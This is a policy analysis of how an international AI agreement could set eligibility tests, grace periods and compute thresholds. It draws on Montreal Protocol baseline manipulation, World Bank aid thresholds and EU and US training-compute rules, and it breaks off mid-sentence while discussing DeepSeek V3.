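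The Russian evidence is harder to attribute to other causes. Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, Kyoto's parallel scheme for projects in industrialised countries. In 2011 three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another very strong greenhouse gas, removed safeguards from their project documents, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that all the Russian projects of this kind increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. At two or more of the plants, output of the main product did not increase to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). If demand for the product had caused the extra waste,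 output should have risen too.

These factory managers controlled the measured quantity, and their companies kept the money. A government that wants to inflate its national baseline has to act through importers and manufacturers, and a different government may be in office when the benefit arrives. Countries will probably respond more slowly and weakly than factories do, unless companies can collect the benefit themselves.

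### Whether governments understate their income

National income looks like a good exogenous criterion because a country cannot easily change it, though it may be able to change how rich it appears. The best place to look for evidence of this is the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries. Since 1987 it has based eligibility partly on whether income per person is below a threshold.

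A country can gain a lot by staying below the threshold. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) found that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59 per cent on average after a country crosses it, because other donors also give less. A country whose aid was worth 10 per cent of national income would lose almost 6 per cent of that income. If it were 3 per cent above the threshold, it would in theory come out ahead by becoming 3 per cent poorer. Understating its income by 3 per cent would cost it much less. No sensible government would try to shrink its economy instead, since its people would bear the loss and income is hard to control so precisely.

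Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs of under-reporting in how countries' reported incomes were distributed around the threshold. They compared figures from the World Bank's online database, which statisticians revise heavily over the years, with figures from old printed editions of the World Bank Atlas, which are much closer to what officials saw at the time. The printed figures showed patterns consistent with under-reporting, but only among countries that depended on aid. This result survived various changes to the statistical model but was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. The revised figures showed no sign of under-reporting.

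Another paper, *Aid, Eligibility Rules and Manipulation of Reported Income Levels*, found no significant bunching just below the same threshold in tests it called preliminary, and concluded that under-reporting is probably rare. If the tests used revised figures, the two papers do not conflict, because the revisions seem to remove most or all of the distortion. A few aid-dependent governments may have lowered their early figures, but nobody has shown that this was common. Their response was much weaker than the factories', even though they had much to gain, which supports using income rather than activity as a criterion.

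Honest errors in a country's statistics may matter more than deliberate manipulation. Jerven has argued that economists know little about poor countries and even less about the poor people who live in them. In 2010 Ghana's statisticians updated their methods and raised their estimate of the country's economy by about 60 per cent. Ghanaians' actual incomes had not changed, but a revision that large can move a country past an eligibility threshold.

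### Where income and other fixed facts fall short

The most serious objection to an income test is that income per person is a poor measure of how much harm a country could do. A country of 200 million people with an income of 2,000 dollars each has an economy of 400 billion dollars. Spending a billion dollars to train a leading AI model would use a quarter of one per cent of that. Such a country could afford the training despite its low income per person, although most such countries lack the chips and engineers.

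Average income also hides differences within a country. BusinessLIVE's *Generic indicator sets back fight against poverty* (2020) asks how Sandton, the rich business district of Johannesburg, and Alexandra, a poor township nearby, can both count as upper middle income. With AI, the average could hide capability instead of poverty, because a country could host a cluster of powerful data centres that barely raises its average income.

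An old developing-country category can be a loose fit for countries' present activity, as HFC consumption shows. In 2024 consumption per person, in carbon dioxide equivalent, was 1,162 kilograms in Bahrain, 403 in China, 46 in India and 1.5 in Ethiopia, all classed as developing countries under Article 5. It was 499 kilograms in the United States and 77 in the EU, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. China's figure includes gas that its factories put into air conditioners for export. Article 5 parties as a whole used about 185 kilograms per person, and the other parties roughly 220. The Secretariat's table gives 162 for the other parties, but it appears to count the EU's population twice.

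The treaty itself caused part of the convergence, since rich countries had already started their cuts. But a class that includes both Bahrain and Ethiopia gives an official almost no information about how much refrigerant a country uses.

Fixed facts also go out of date. Nobody can manipulate a country's 1990 income, but that figure describes the country only as it was then. A permanent list of countries would be the hardest test to manipulate, but the climate convention's annexes show how badly such a list can age. Current figures describe a country better but are easier to manipulate. AI probably makes this trade-off worse, because a country's position in the industry can change within a few years.

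If an agreement aims to limit a dangerous activity, its eligibility test still has to refer to that activity somewhere. The difficulty is doing this without giving any country an easy and harmful way to qualify.

### Remedies

Negotiators can remove most of the incentive by using data from years that are already over, as they did for rich countries' HFC baselines. China did something similar when it began to subsidise HFC-23 destruction after the international credits lost their value. It paid less than the credits had and excluded plants completed after the programme started, according to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*. The exclusion meant that nobody could build a new plant to collect the money. The eleven subsidised producers eliminated 98 per cent of their HFC-23, according to UN documents based on reports verified by the World Bank.

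A cut-off date can leave out activity that the policy still needs to reach. Inside Climate News counted thirteen newer plants or expansions that got no subsidy. They were supposed to burn their waste gas anyway, but an expert at Peking University said officials did not really check what these companies reported.

Relying on past data also puts growing countries at a disadvantage. A country whose HFC use grew by 8 per cent a year from 2012 would have been using 2.5 times as much by 2024, so a freeze at the 2012 level would have meant an immediate cut of 60 per cent. Negotiators could reduce this disadvantage by multiplying every country's past use by the same growth factor. The HCFC part of the Kigali formula does something similar. It adds room for growth based on figures for 2009 and 2010, which a country could no longer change by buying more in 2016.

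However, the parties chose 2009 and 2010 as the baseline years for HCFCs while both years were still in the future. An extra tonne of HCFCs in 2009 raised a country's HCFC baseline by half a tonne, and in 2016 it turned out to raise the HFC baseline by 0.325 tonnes as well. A government that notices this may keep its figures high in case somebody uses them again. For AI, a safe reference year would have to come before governments seriously expected a treaty.

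Another option is to ignore a party's own record and use an outside standard. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23. If the rules assumed 1 per cent waste at every plant, the invented factory would earn credits for at most 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, whether it made 300 or 600, so it would gain nothing by running the process badly. It could still make more HCFC-22 to get more credits, so the rules would also need to limit how much HCFC-22 production could earn them.

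Averaging a baseline over several years reduces what a country gains by inflating it, but the gain stays large unless the average covers many years. The Kigali limits from 2024 to 2044 add up to 16.4 times the baseline. An extra tonne in one year would therefore allow 16.4 more tonnes later if the baseline came from that year alone, 5.5 tonnes with a three-year average, and 1.6 tonnes with a ten-year average. The average would have to cover at least seventeen years before an extra tonne allowed less than one tonne later. Averages also reduce the effect of a single odd year, but a median does this better. Belize's three original figures were roughly 74,000, 1,138,000 and 122,000 tonnes. Their average is 444,000, but their median is 122,000, fairly close to the corrected average of 105,000. A country would usually have to inflate two of the three years to inflate the median.

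Averaging incomes over several years reduces the effect of an unusual year in the same way. Kerner and colleagues' findings suggest using income figures that are perhaps five years old, because statisticians have had time to revise them. The delay would matter little for income, which usually changes slowly, but a five-year-old measure of AI activity could miss an entire industry.

Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, especially if different organisations collect them. An official who can distort the national accounts may have no influence over a survey of child mortality. Under the UN test for least developed countries, a country that wants to stay in the class has to look weak on more than its income. But adding health and education measures does not fix the weak link between poverty and risk, because a country can be poor, badly educated and exposed to drought and still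 host a large data centre.

An agreement can combine an income test with an activity ceiling, as the Montreal Protocol combined its list of developing countries with a consumption test. In an AI agreement, the income test could use revised figures from past years and keep out rich countries that might shrink or disguise their AI activity to qualify. The ceiling would exclude a country that has a low average income but trains very powerful models.

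The ceiling is again a test whose result a country can change, but the incentive it creates is mostly useful, as it was with the 0.3-kilogram limit. A poor country near the ceiling could keep its lighter terms by limiting the largest training runs. The agreement could add duties in steps as activity rises, so that a country would not lose those terms all at once. It could also apply the ceiling only to duties on frontier training, so that a country with a single large project would still get help setting up a regulator.

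Under-reporting would still be a risk. A government that stood to lose its exemption over one foreign company's data centre could send the company away or choose not to look closely at what it was doing. Air samples exposed unreported CFC-11 emissions from China. An AI agreement would need a comparable check that did not depend on the exempt government's own figures, perhaps records of chip sales or electricity use.

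## Which obligations an AI agreement could relax, and for how long

The Montreal Protocol could allow long delays with little harm because damage to the ozone layer adds up across countries, and most countries add little. The same is true of the HFCs it now covers. Ethiopia used about 200,000 tonnes of them in 2024, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. If it used twice as much for ten years, the extra would be about 2 million tonnes, roughly what China uses in 30 hours.

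Some of the harms people fear from AI work differently, because one laboratory that lost control of a very capable system could do enormous damage however careful everyone else had been. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, calls a problem "weakest-link" when the result depends on whoever does least. The usual example is smallpox, which vaccination had removed from almost every country by 1977, but the world was not safe from it until the last outbreak, in Somalia, ended.

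### Harms that add up and harms that need one failure

Many AI harms stay inside the country that allows them. If a welfare office uses a biased system to refuse claims, the people who lose money live in that country, so a government that delays its rules on such systems mostly hurts its own residents. Other harms, such as online fraud, fake videos and the carbon emissions of data centres, cross borders, and each country adds to a shared total, much as with refrigerant emissions. A small country that acts late on these adds only a little to the total, unless the activity moves there to escape rules elsewhere.

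The weakest-link pattern fits loss of control over an advanced system and the use of AI to make a biological weapon. It also fits the publication of a dangerous model's weights, the parameters that make it work, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.

How closely these cases fit depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose ten developers each have some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and safety rules cut that chance from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and the risks are independent.) The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is then

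no developer follows the rules: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

all ten follow them: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1.0%

nine follow them: 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.98) = 2.9%

The exempt developer almost triples the remaining risk, but the rules still remove most of the original danger. Now suppose that a developer without rules has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe:

nine follow the rules: 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.1) = 90.1%

In this case the other nine developers' care does almost nothing to reduce the overall risk. AI is therefore close to a pure weakest-link problem only if careless development is very likely to end in disaster. When that risk is lower, the total risk is roughly the sum of each developer's contribution, as with emissions. Even then, AI differs from ozone in two ways. A developer's risk depends on its model, so a small state with one advanced laboratory can matter as much as a large state. And a country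 cannot make up for a catastrophe by being more careful afterwards.

Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they think anyone who builds it soon would threaten everybody, so a halt "must extend to all countries". They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything, though most respondents gave a lower figure. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a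 milder treaty and note that experts dispute how likely such scenarios are and how soon they might happen.

Concern about the weakest participant extends beyond people who want a halt. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, warns that a regulatory gap in one country could become a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

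Governments can decide which duties to relax without first settling how likely the risks are. If relaxing a duty saves a poor country very little, even a small risk is enough reason to keep the duty.

### Duties that can wait and duties that cannot

Whether an obligation can be delayed depends on what could go wrong during the delay and how much a poor country would save by delaying it. The table applies to a country that has no large AI developer when it joins.

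| Duty | What the country has to do | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a set limit | Pass and enforce a law | No |
| Licences for large training runs | Staff an office that can judge applications | The office can wait, but the need for a licence cannot |
| Reports on large groups of AI chips | Keep a register, which may be empty | No |
| Reports on everyday uses of AI | Collect data from many organisations | Yes, for years |
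| Inspection of large data centres | Let inspectors in | No, though training local inspectors can take time |
| Rules on bias, privacy and disclosure | Pay for regulators and courts | Yes, from other countries' point of view |
| Membership fees | Pay | Yes, indefinitely |

A ban on training models above a certain limit is the most dangerous obligation to delay, and for most countries it is also the easiest to obey. A country with no developer near the limit gives up only the option of training such models later. Some governments may value that option highly, but a delay is a poor way to compensate them for losing it. A delay long enough for the country to use the option would allow the training that the ban is meant to stop, and a shorter one would be of almost no value to the country.

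Licences are harder, because somebody has to judge whether a planned model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that even specialists consider the testing of models an immature science, and that the UK's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A ministry with two or three AI officials will not do better. An agreement could give such a country ten years to open a licensing office but forbid unlicensed training from the first day. Until the office opened, a developer that wanted to train a large model there would need a licence from another party or a joint body. The country would save on salaries without creating a gap in the rules. But it would have to let foreign officials decide what its companies may train, which some governments would refuse.

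A register of AI chips takes little work to keep where there are few chips. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. A register started late is hard to complete, because buyers will already have scattered the chips. Scher and colleagues would allow chips outside monitored sites only in groups no more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the register would have to cover some fairly small sites. Using the register to set later limits would give governments a reason to inflate their figures, as the Montreal Protocol's future baselines did, so the agreement should also rule out that use.

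Inspection costs the host country little if an international agency pays for it. Governments are more likely to object because they want to keep secrets, and ten extra years to comply would not change that. The number of inspections can instead scale with the number of chips in a country, so that a country with none is rarely inspected.

Fees are the easiest duty to waive. The UN caps each least developed country's share of its regular budget at 0.01 per cent. If an AI agency used the same scale, exempting all 44 would cost the other members at most 0.44 per cent of the budget, or $880,000 a year for an agency that spends $200 million.

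### What the proposed treaties ask of poorer countries

The most detailed drafts come from researchers and campaigners, and most of them put the same central duties on every state. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early example, would have banned models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and required every party to regulate those above 10²¹. Each state would also have had to report the locations of its large groups of chips. The draft has one sentence on poorer countries, in which the parties promise to work "in good-faith" to spread the benefits of safe AI, with no sum or date specified. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 contained a similar promise to "facilitate" aid, which China and India found insufficient.

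Miotti's lower threshold would also have created work for governments almost everywhere. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reaches 10²¹ in

10²¹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A university department with a single good chip could therefore have come under the rules. The same chip would need about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A high threshold can thus have much the same effect as an exemption, because it leaves most countries with nothing to regulate.

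Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²². Every party would have the same basic duty to prevent superintelligence within its borders. As incentives to join, countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could not get advanced chips, and might face sanctions or stronger measures if they tried to build superintelligence. The plan has stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building, but these depend on political will and apply to the world as a whole, without giving poor countries a later date to comply.

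The United States and China alone would make up the first executive council, though others could join it later. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a majority of the developing countries had to support any tightening of the limits that went to a vote. The plan assumes that the two powers' influence will bring in nearly everyone else. That assumption may be right, but countries that join under pressure have less reason to report honestly.

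The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models, the developer's security and its management, and could pause a project that was too risky. The paper places global inequality outside its scope. The institutes it lists are in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, all rich. A poorer country under this treaty would probably depend on foreign institutes to decide whether its developers could continue, at least at first. Relying on them would save the country money but could easily cause resentment.

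A July 2026 plan from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation tries to make the common duties so narrow that few countries would need relief from them. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, takes the idea from banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system, and left most other banking rules to each country. The plan sorts AI rules into three layers:

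- binding rules on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show exceptional abilities
- voluntary cooperation on matters such as testing methods and incident reports
- national choice on everything else, including data, content and industrial policy

The binding rules would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. Poorer countries would get help with access to AI instead of lighter rules. Stauffacher compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. He also treats that treaty as a warning, since many developing countries believe the help fell short. He concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early".

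The World Internet Conference comes closest to asking for tiers of states. It wants responsibilities to vary with a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and cites the climate convention and the WTO as models. Both are awkward models, because the convention's lists of countries barely changed as countries grew richer and the WTO lets members classify themselves as developing. The three criteria can also imply different responsibilities for the same country, as they do for China.

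The framework partly avoids this problem by leaving responsibility for frontier models with the leading developers. A Chinese company at the frontier would have full duties regardless of China's class. The rule works less well for a company that is catching up, because it may approach a dangerous capability before anybody counts it as a leader.

### What organisations in developing countries want

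Developing countries' advocates rarely ask for more time. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, sets out seven priorities, including a global fund for AI, compulsory sharing of technology, control over national data and a real part in setting safety standards. None of the seven is an exemption or a grace period. The nearest is a call for "interoperability, not uniformity", which would let countries write different rules as long as the rules worked together. The South Centre also asks for help to build institutions that can test and verify AI systems, so it treats the ability to regulate as something poorer countries want but lack.

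*Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports on a joint statement by two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. They want common but differentiated responsibilities, an older principle from climate diplomacy, and a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries. They also call for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as social scoring, spyware and remote face recognition. In their view, differentiation means that rich countries should do and pay more, while people in poor countries deserve the same protection now.

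There is a good case against relaxing rights rules just because the harm stays within one country. Other governments lose nothing from such a delay, and the people it harms have no seat in the negotiation. An agreement could reasonably delay the paperwork, such as detailed impact assessments, while applying a short list of prohibitions in every country from the start.

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, make the strongest case for phasing. They argue that developing countries differ too much to form one class, and sort them into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI. Most African Union members put development first. Members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, adapt outside rules through flexible regional guidelines. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape the rules themselves. Small Pacific and Caribbean states depend heavily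 on international organisations for tools and advice.

For that last group, the report recommends starting with data protection, open public purchasing, simple risk assessments and staff training. Countries would then build supervised test schemes and local-language datasets, and take on high-risk systems and model evaluation only in a third phase. The phases follow this order because a country that has not yet put basic data protection into effect could occupy its few officials with complicated forms and end up no safer. The report sets a modest target of three to five certified technical regulators in each least developed country within three years.

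That order makes sense for a country with no powerful computers. The difficulty is that the same report also wants every region to have a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end chips. At the speed assumed above, such a centre would do

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The centre would pass the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft in about three days and reach 10²⁶ in about 290 days. A centre like that would need inspectors when it opened, even if its host country had not yet reached the third phase. The phases should therefore depend on what a country hosts as well as what its officials can do.

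The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both Article 5 parties and can afford large amounts of computing power. Delaying frontier duties for them could matter within a few years, while the same delay for the Pacific islands would change almost nothing.

### Sharing benefits instead of granting time

If the most important duties cannot wait, an agreement needs another way to make them worth accepting. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefit that countries could share. They could provide resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, engineers and training methods. They could give access to finished systems through apps, paid APIs or downloadable models. Or they could share money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes they pay.

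These options carry different risks. Chips and training methods increase a country's independence the most, but they also bring it closer to building a dangerous model. A paid connection to a hosted model is easier to control than a downloaded model, because the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Money adds no capability directly, but a government can spend it on chips.

Stauffacher wants development banks to support open models that any country can adapt, such as the Swiss model Apertus. This seems safe for ordinary models and would help countries with little computing power of their own. It would conflict with his binding rules if the open models approached the abilities those rules cover, so the funding would also need a limit on how capable the models can be.

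Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could make access to the benefits depend on compliance with safety rules. This would work a little like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, since a country that broke the agreement would lose something it valued. Unlike grants from the Multilateral Fund, the benefits would not require anyone to calculate the cost of compliance.

The offer has to exceed what countries would get anyway. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are already sold in most of the world, so promising access to them is a weak inducement. Threatening to remove them might be stronger, but it would illustrate Dennis and colleagues' worry that powerful states could use benefits to coerce weaker ones. Governments that fear such coercion will want a court or a vote of the parties to decide when access stops.

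Negotiators would also have to decide which countries to pay. Benefits meant to reduce poverty should go to the poorest countries, while benefits meant to prevent a dangerous project should go to the countries most able to start one. An income test does not separate these aims. Dennis and colleagues use the World Bank's definition of low- and middle-income countries, which covered incomes of up to 14,005 dollars per person in 2023. China qualified at roughly 13,400 dollars, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were above the limit. Separate budgets for the two aims would be clearer, though donors may object to paying a rich state to forgo a dangerous project.

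### How long a delay could last

A delay from the frontier rules becomes dangerous once a developer in an exempt country can train a model that the agreement forbids elsewhere. That moment comes closer every year even if the country buys no chips, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues put the fall at about threefold a year:

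after three years: 3³ = 27 times less

after ten years: 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 times less

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. On this trend it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years and 1.7 × 10²² in ten, which sixteen H100s could do in a month. A ten-year grace period like the original one in Article 5 could therefore begin when only the richest companies could train a model with that capability and end when a small firm could.

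The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which analysed language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the computation needed was by then falling about fourfold a year.

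The length of a safe delay also depends on how far behind the exempt country starts and how fast it adds computing power. If the capability needs G times more computation than the country's largest developer can use, the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, and the developer's computing grows by a factor of h, the gap closes after

t = ln G / ln(g × h) years

The table takes a developer that can manage 10²⁴ FLOP when the capability needs 10²⁷, so G is 1,000.

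| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall in three years | Fall in ten years | Gap closes if the developer's computing stays the same | Gap closes if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Ho's range) | 6-fold | 380-fold | 11.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold (MIRI draft) | 27-fold | 59,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 64-fold | 1 million-fold | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
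| 5.3-fold (fast end of Ho's range) | 147-fold | 17 million-fold | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

A ten-year delay is safe in this example only if efficiency improves slowly and the developer gets no more computing power. If its computing power doubles every year, the longest safe delay is three to five years, and a careful negotiator would choose a shorter one.

None of these dates is firm. Ho's group measured how well models predict text, which may not track dangerous abilities, and nobody knows whether dangerous systems will need 10²⁷ FLOP or a very different amount. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. At the threefold rate, another jump of that size would shorten a delay by almost two years. An exempt developer could save still more computation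 by starting from a published model instead of training its own. But a country with enough chips may still lack the engineers, data or electricity to use them well.

As a rough check on the calculation, the MIRI draft estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would reach their present level in "a couple of years". That competitor would probably be in a rich or fast-growing country, so the figure is of little use for Chad or Fiji. But it suggests that any class that includes the next few contenders could have only a very short delay before frontier rules apply.

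A fixed compute limit for exempt countries would not solve the problem, because it would become looser as methods improve. At the threefold rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in ten years what takes 5.9 × 10²⁸ today, far above even the top of Stauffacher's range. Miotti therefore wanted the parties to review the limits every year and expected them to fall. But a limit that fell threefold a year would go from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years. It would by then cover the university department with one chip, so the rules would begin to affect countries that had joined because they were unaffected.

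Scher and colleagues would restrict research into cheaper ways to train advanced AI, so that training costs fall more slowly. Exempting any country from this duty would weaken the limits everywhere, because a method published in one country can be used in all the others. The restriction would also bind scientists who own no large computers, so of the duties that apply to every country, it may be the hardest for poorer countries to accept.

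An agreement that grants a country a delay could end it when the country acquires a certain amount of computing power, or by a fixed date at the latest. For example, a country might keep its simpler rules until it hosted 1,000 H100s, which can perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Its government would have to notify the agency before the chips arrived, because a month is too short to set up inspections.

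## Compute thresholds and how developers could respond

Existing AI laws sort models into classes, mostly by training compute, whereas a limit on the number of chips a country hosts sorts countries. These laws place heavier duties on anyone who develops a model using more than a set number of training operations. Negotiators would probably borrow these thresholds for an international agreement, which would then have the same weaknesses.

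### Why regulators count operations

Regulators use the number of operations needed to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it is, because more computation has usually produced more capable models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct. But people often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. A developer can estimate the number of operations before a large training run starts, because it has to reserve chips well in advance.

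Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that every model needs compute to train, that the amount used can be measured objectively, and that an inspector can check it afterwards. The expense of large training runs also keeps universities and small companies out of the tier with heavier obligations. The European Commission estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. But compute does not track every risk, and better training methods could make a dangerous model cheaper to train. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want to use a threshold as a filter to pick out the models that need a closer look.

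### The figures in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced and therefore to pose "systemic risk". The EU kept this threshold when it amended the Act in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has not begun.

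A developer can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safety measures make the model harmless. The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ in the heavier class if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above the threshold. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

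The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than this amount, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same threshold appears in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In California, developers of models above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with large revenues have further duties.

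SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) or other material changes the developer makes. The state law gives much less detail than the EU on what else belongs in the total.

### What the EU counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission adds it up. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

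| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Making private training data, including data the developer discards | Making training data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in | Training a "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from |
| | Experiments that only taught the engineers something |

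Take an invented model:

main training run = 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

later fine-tuning = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

making private training data = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

total = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is 5 per cent over the threshold. Even if the developer had kept only a tenth of the data it generated, all 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate it would still count. If the developer had made the data publicly accessible, the total would be 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the presumption would not apply, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other data on the internet.

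The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgment. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith and have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. This tolerance is sensible for an estimate made before training, but it makes small differences near the threshold hard to interpret.

The uncounted experiments can use much more compute in total than the final run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that final training runs were a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The industry's own rule, the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, also leaves out versions of a model that a developer tries and then abandons. This has a practical reason, since the lessons of one experiment may go into many later models. But it also means that a developer can spend heavily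 on finding ways to train with less compute, and only the final run counts toward the threshold.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

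The rule uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation. A fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed limit. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

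### Which responses reduce the risk

Training a smaller model is the response that legislators would most like to see, but a small cut does little. Suppose a developer cuts a run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP and trims the number of parameters and the training data equally. Each falls by about 9 per cent, which leaves a slightly weaker model. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the missing capability returns in

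ln 1.2 / ln 3 = 0.17 years, or two months

On the same trend, it would take about two years to undo the effect of cutting a training run from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold therefore gains useful time if it deters developers from much larger runs, but almost none if it only leads them to shrink runs that would have been just above it.

A developer can also train a model with less compute and have it use more when it runs, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Neither the EU nor the Californian threshold counts this later compute unless the developer uses it to train a model further. The model may be as capable as a larger one on hard problems, so this approach can reduce the compute that counts towards the thresholds without reducing the risk. However, it makes each use more expensive, which limits how many copies somebody can run at once.

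That expense discourages companies with many customers from doing this. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that produces a trillion tokens a day. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the daily total is

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

If a model trained with less compute needs twice as many tokens per answer, running it takes an extra 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. After 100 days that adds up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the developer saved by cutting its training run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶. The switch makes more sense for a model that few people use, such as one a company keeps for its own research. Such a model could still be very dangerous, and a rule that covers only training would miss it even though its developer has the strongest incentive to make the switch.

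Greater efficiency lowers the count without making the model any safer. One common method divides the model into parts and uses only some of them for each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way in 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

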